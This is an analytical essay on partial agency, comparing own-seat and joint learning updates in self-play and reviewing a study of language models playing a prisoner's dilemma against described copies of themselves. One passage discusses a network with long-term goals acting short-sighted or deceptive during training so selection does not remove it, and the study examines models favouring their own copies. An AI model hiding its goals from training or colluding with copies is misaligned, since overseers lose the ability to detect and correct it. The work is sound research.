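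More generally, learning needs repetition. A learner tries something, gets feedback and tries again, and the feedback from one attempt usually isn't used to evaluate decisions made in another. Discounting has a similar effect because it makes distant consequences almost irrelevant. Demski doesn't claim that all learning algorithms produce partial agents, and he allows that some methods could achieve aspects of full agency, such as cooperation between copies.

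Self-play with shared returns is one of those methods. It is easy to do in a simulator, which can restart the game as often as necessary and record each seat's return. Demski grants in a reply to a commenter that a simulated environment allows optimization from the outside, and with it full agency. His "default" therefore describes learners whose feedback stays close to the decision that produced it. In self-play, a programmer can depart from that default by changing one line of code.

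### The replies

One commenter suggested that learning algorithms don't learn to manipulate their data because they usually assume that each example is independent of the others, so they can't represent the effect of one answer on the next question. Demski at first agreed but later decided that this assumption wasn't the reason. Some prediction methods drop it and still don't learn to manipulate their data, because they score each hypothesis by how well it predicts, regardless of which hypothesis influenced the outcome.

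Another commenter claimed that evolutionary algorithms tend to escape partial agency if they run for long enough. The commenter argued that a parameter value that makes future examples easier is more likely to survive than one that only helps with the current example. Demski doubted that the effect would last, since mutation could remove the value. In November 2019 the commenter withdrew the argument as incorrect.

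Whether the claim holds depends on whether candidates share tasks, because an evolutionary algorithm has no built-in tendency to favour or reject sacrifices for the future. Suppose one candidate in a population gives up 1 point to make the next task 3 points easier. If all candidates share the same tasks, it scores 2 and the others score 3, so it comes last. If each candidate has its own tasks, it scores 2 and the others score 0, so it comes first. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, each learner had its own environment, and selection did favour such sacrifices. When context swapping passed the benefit to a competitor, most of the effect vanished.

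Demski gives a similar example from biology. Natural selection favours a gene that spreads faster than its rivals, and a gene can do this by harming organisms that don't carry it. A population can therefore evolve in a way that is bad for all its members, similar to what happens with the own-seat learner in the prisoner's dilemma.

Other replies concerned inner optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for actions that serve some goal. In the argument about parasites, the parts of a network compete, and those that make sacrifices lose. Demski concedes that this may not hold for an inner optimizer. If one coherent part of the network makes all the decisions, it bears the loss from a sacrifice and also gets the benefit, and no simpler part can model its plan well enough to exploit it. He adds that such a part could still be short-sighted, or could give short-sighted answers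 during training while having longer-term goals.

A commenter pressed this last possibility, suggesting that a network with long-term goals might act short-sighted during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceptive. Training would then not select against it. Such a network might even be simpler than a truly short-sighted one, since ignoring some of an action's consequences is mathematically awkward. Demski agreed that simplicity could matter in practice, but his argument was about the limit of long training, where strategies that sacrifice reward should lose. That argument doesn't cover strategies that sacrifice no reward until training is over.

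### What an update rewards and what a policy pursues

The derivations for own-seat and joint gradients show which changes in behaviour an update makes more likely during training, but not how a trained policy will behave in a new game, which depends on what it learned from the old ones. An own-seat update never rewards a policy for helping its copies when doing so lowers its own return, but the policy could still generalize to behaving that way.

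Suppose a network learns the wardrobe game from own-seat updates and always lifts. At least three aims would produce this behaviour. The network might maximize its own return while taking its partner's behaviour as given. It might maximize its own return on the assumption that a copy of itself will do whatever it does. Or it might maximize the total for both players. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, these aims lead to different choices:

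| Aim | With an exact copy | With a known cooperator | With a known defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return, partner's behaviour given | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Own return, expecting a copy to match | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Total return of both players | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Training on team games can't distinguish these aims. Zero-sum games separate them better. In the quiz, a policy that aimed to maximize the total score would have no incentive to answer correctly, and neither would one that acted as if its copy's score would rise with its own. Own-seat training on the prisoner's dilemma also discourages the second and third aims, but a network might learn to defect in that game and still behave differently in another.

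*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing which of these aims language models have. In its experiment, nine released models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model was told how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and made ten choices at each level.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all at 100%. GPT-4o chose both actions often at every level.

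The models' written reasoning suggests the second aim in the table. Another language model checked it for 17 kinds of justification. All the models treated maximizing their own payoff as important, and they mostly showed no concern for the players' combined welfare. The argument that similar players will make the same choice became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the responses. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determines a model's choice, but in this case the choices were consistent with the reasoning.

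Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. A player who considers switching from policy s to s′ assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay with s. The policy s is an equilibrium if no switch looks profitable:

J(s, s) ≥ J(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s) for every s′.

At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 it picks out the best policy for two exact copies. For a small switch, the slope is the own-seat derivative plus b times the cross term, so b measures how much of the cross term the player takes into account. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is

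−1 − p + b(4 − p).

Always defecting is an equilibrium when b is at most 1/4, and always cooperating is one when b is at least 2/3. For the payoffs in their own experiments, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once b exceeds 1/2.

These two thresholds match those for team spirit, the setting that shares rewards among teammates. At t = 0.4, a player weights its partner's return a quarter as much as its own, and at t = 0.8, two thirds as much. A player who cares somewhat about its partner can therefore behave identically in self-play to a selfish player who expects to be copied. Telling them apart would require pairing them with a different partner, such as a known defector.

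The models' reaction to similarity was often superficial. Gemini and Claude also cooperated when the prompt said that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about the other player's choice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B mostly identified such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the meaningless score was 100%. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some of this cooperation may come from the word "similarity" rather than from any calculation about copies.

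Kundu and colleagues did not train the models, so their study can't show whether own-seat or joint updates led to this behaviour. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, before game training. Garcia Segura and colleagues did train each model on its own returns, as did *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. The models in both studies learned to defect, but they were tested on the same games they were trained on.

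A search found no experiment that trains a policy on own-seat credit and then tests whether it helps its copies in unfamiliar games. Such an experiment could start from one model and train two versions on the same mixed-motive games, one with own-seat updates and the other with joint updates. Both versions and the original model would then play new games with partners described as an exact copy, a stranger who cooperates, or a stranger who defects. The original model is included because it might already cooperate with its copies. If the own-seat version cooperated only with the copy, and did so more than the original model, then training without cross terms would have produced a policy that acts as if they had been included.
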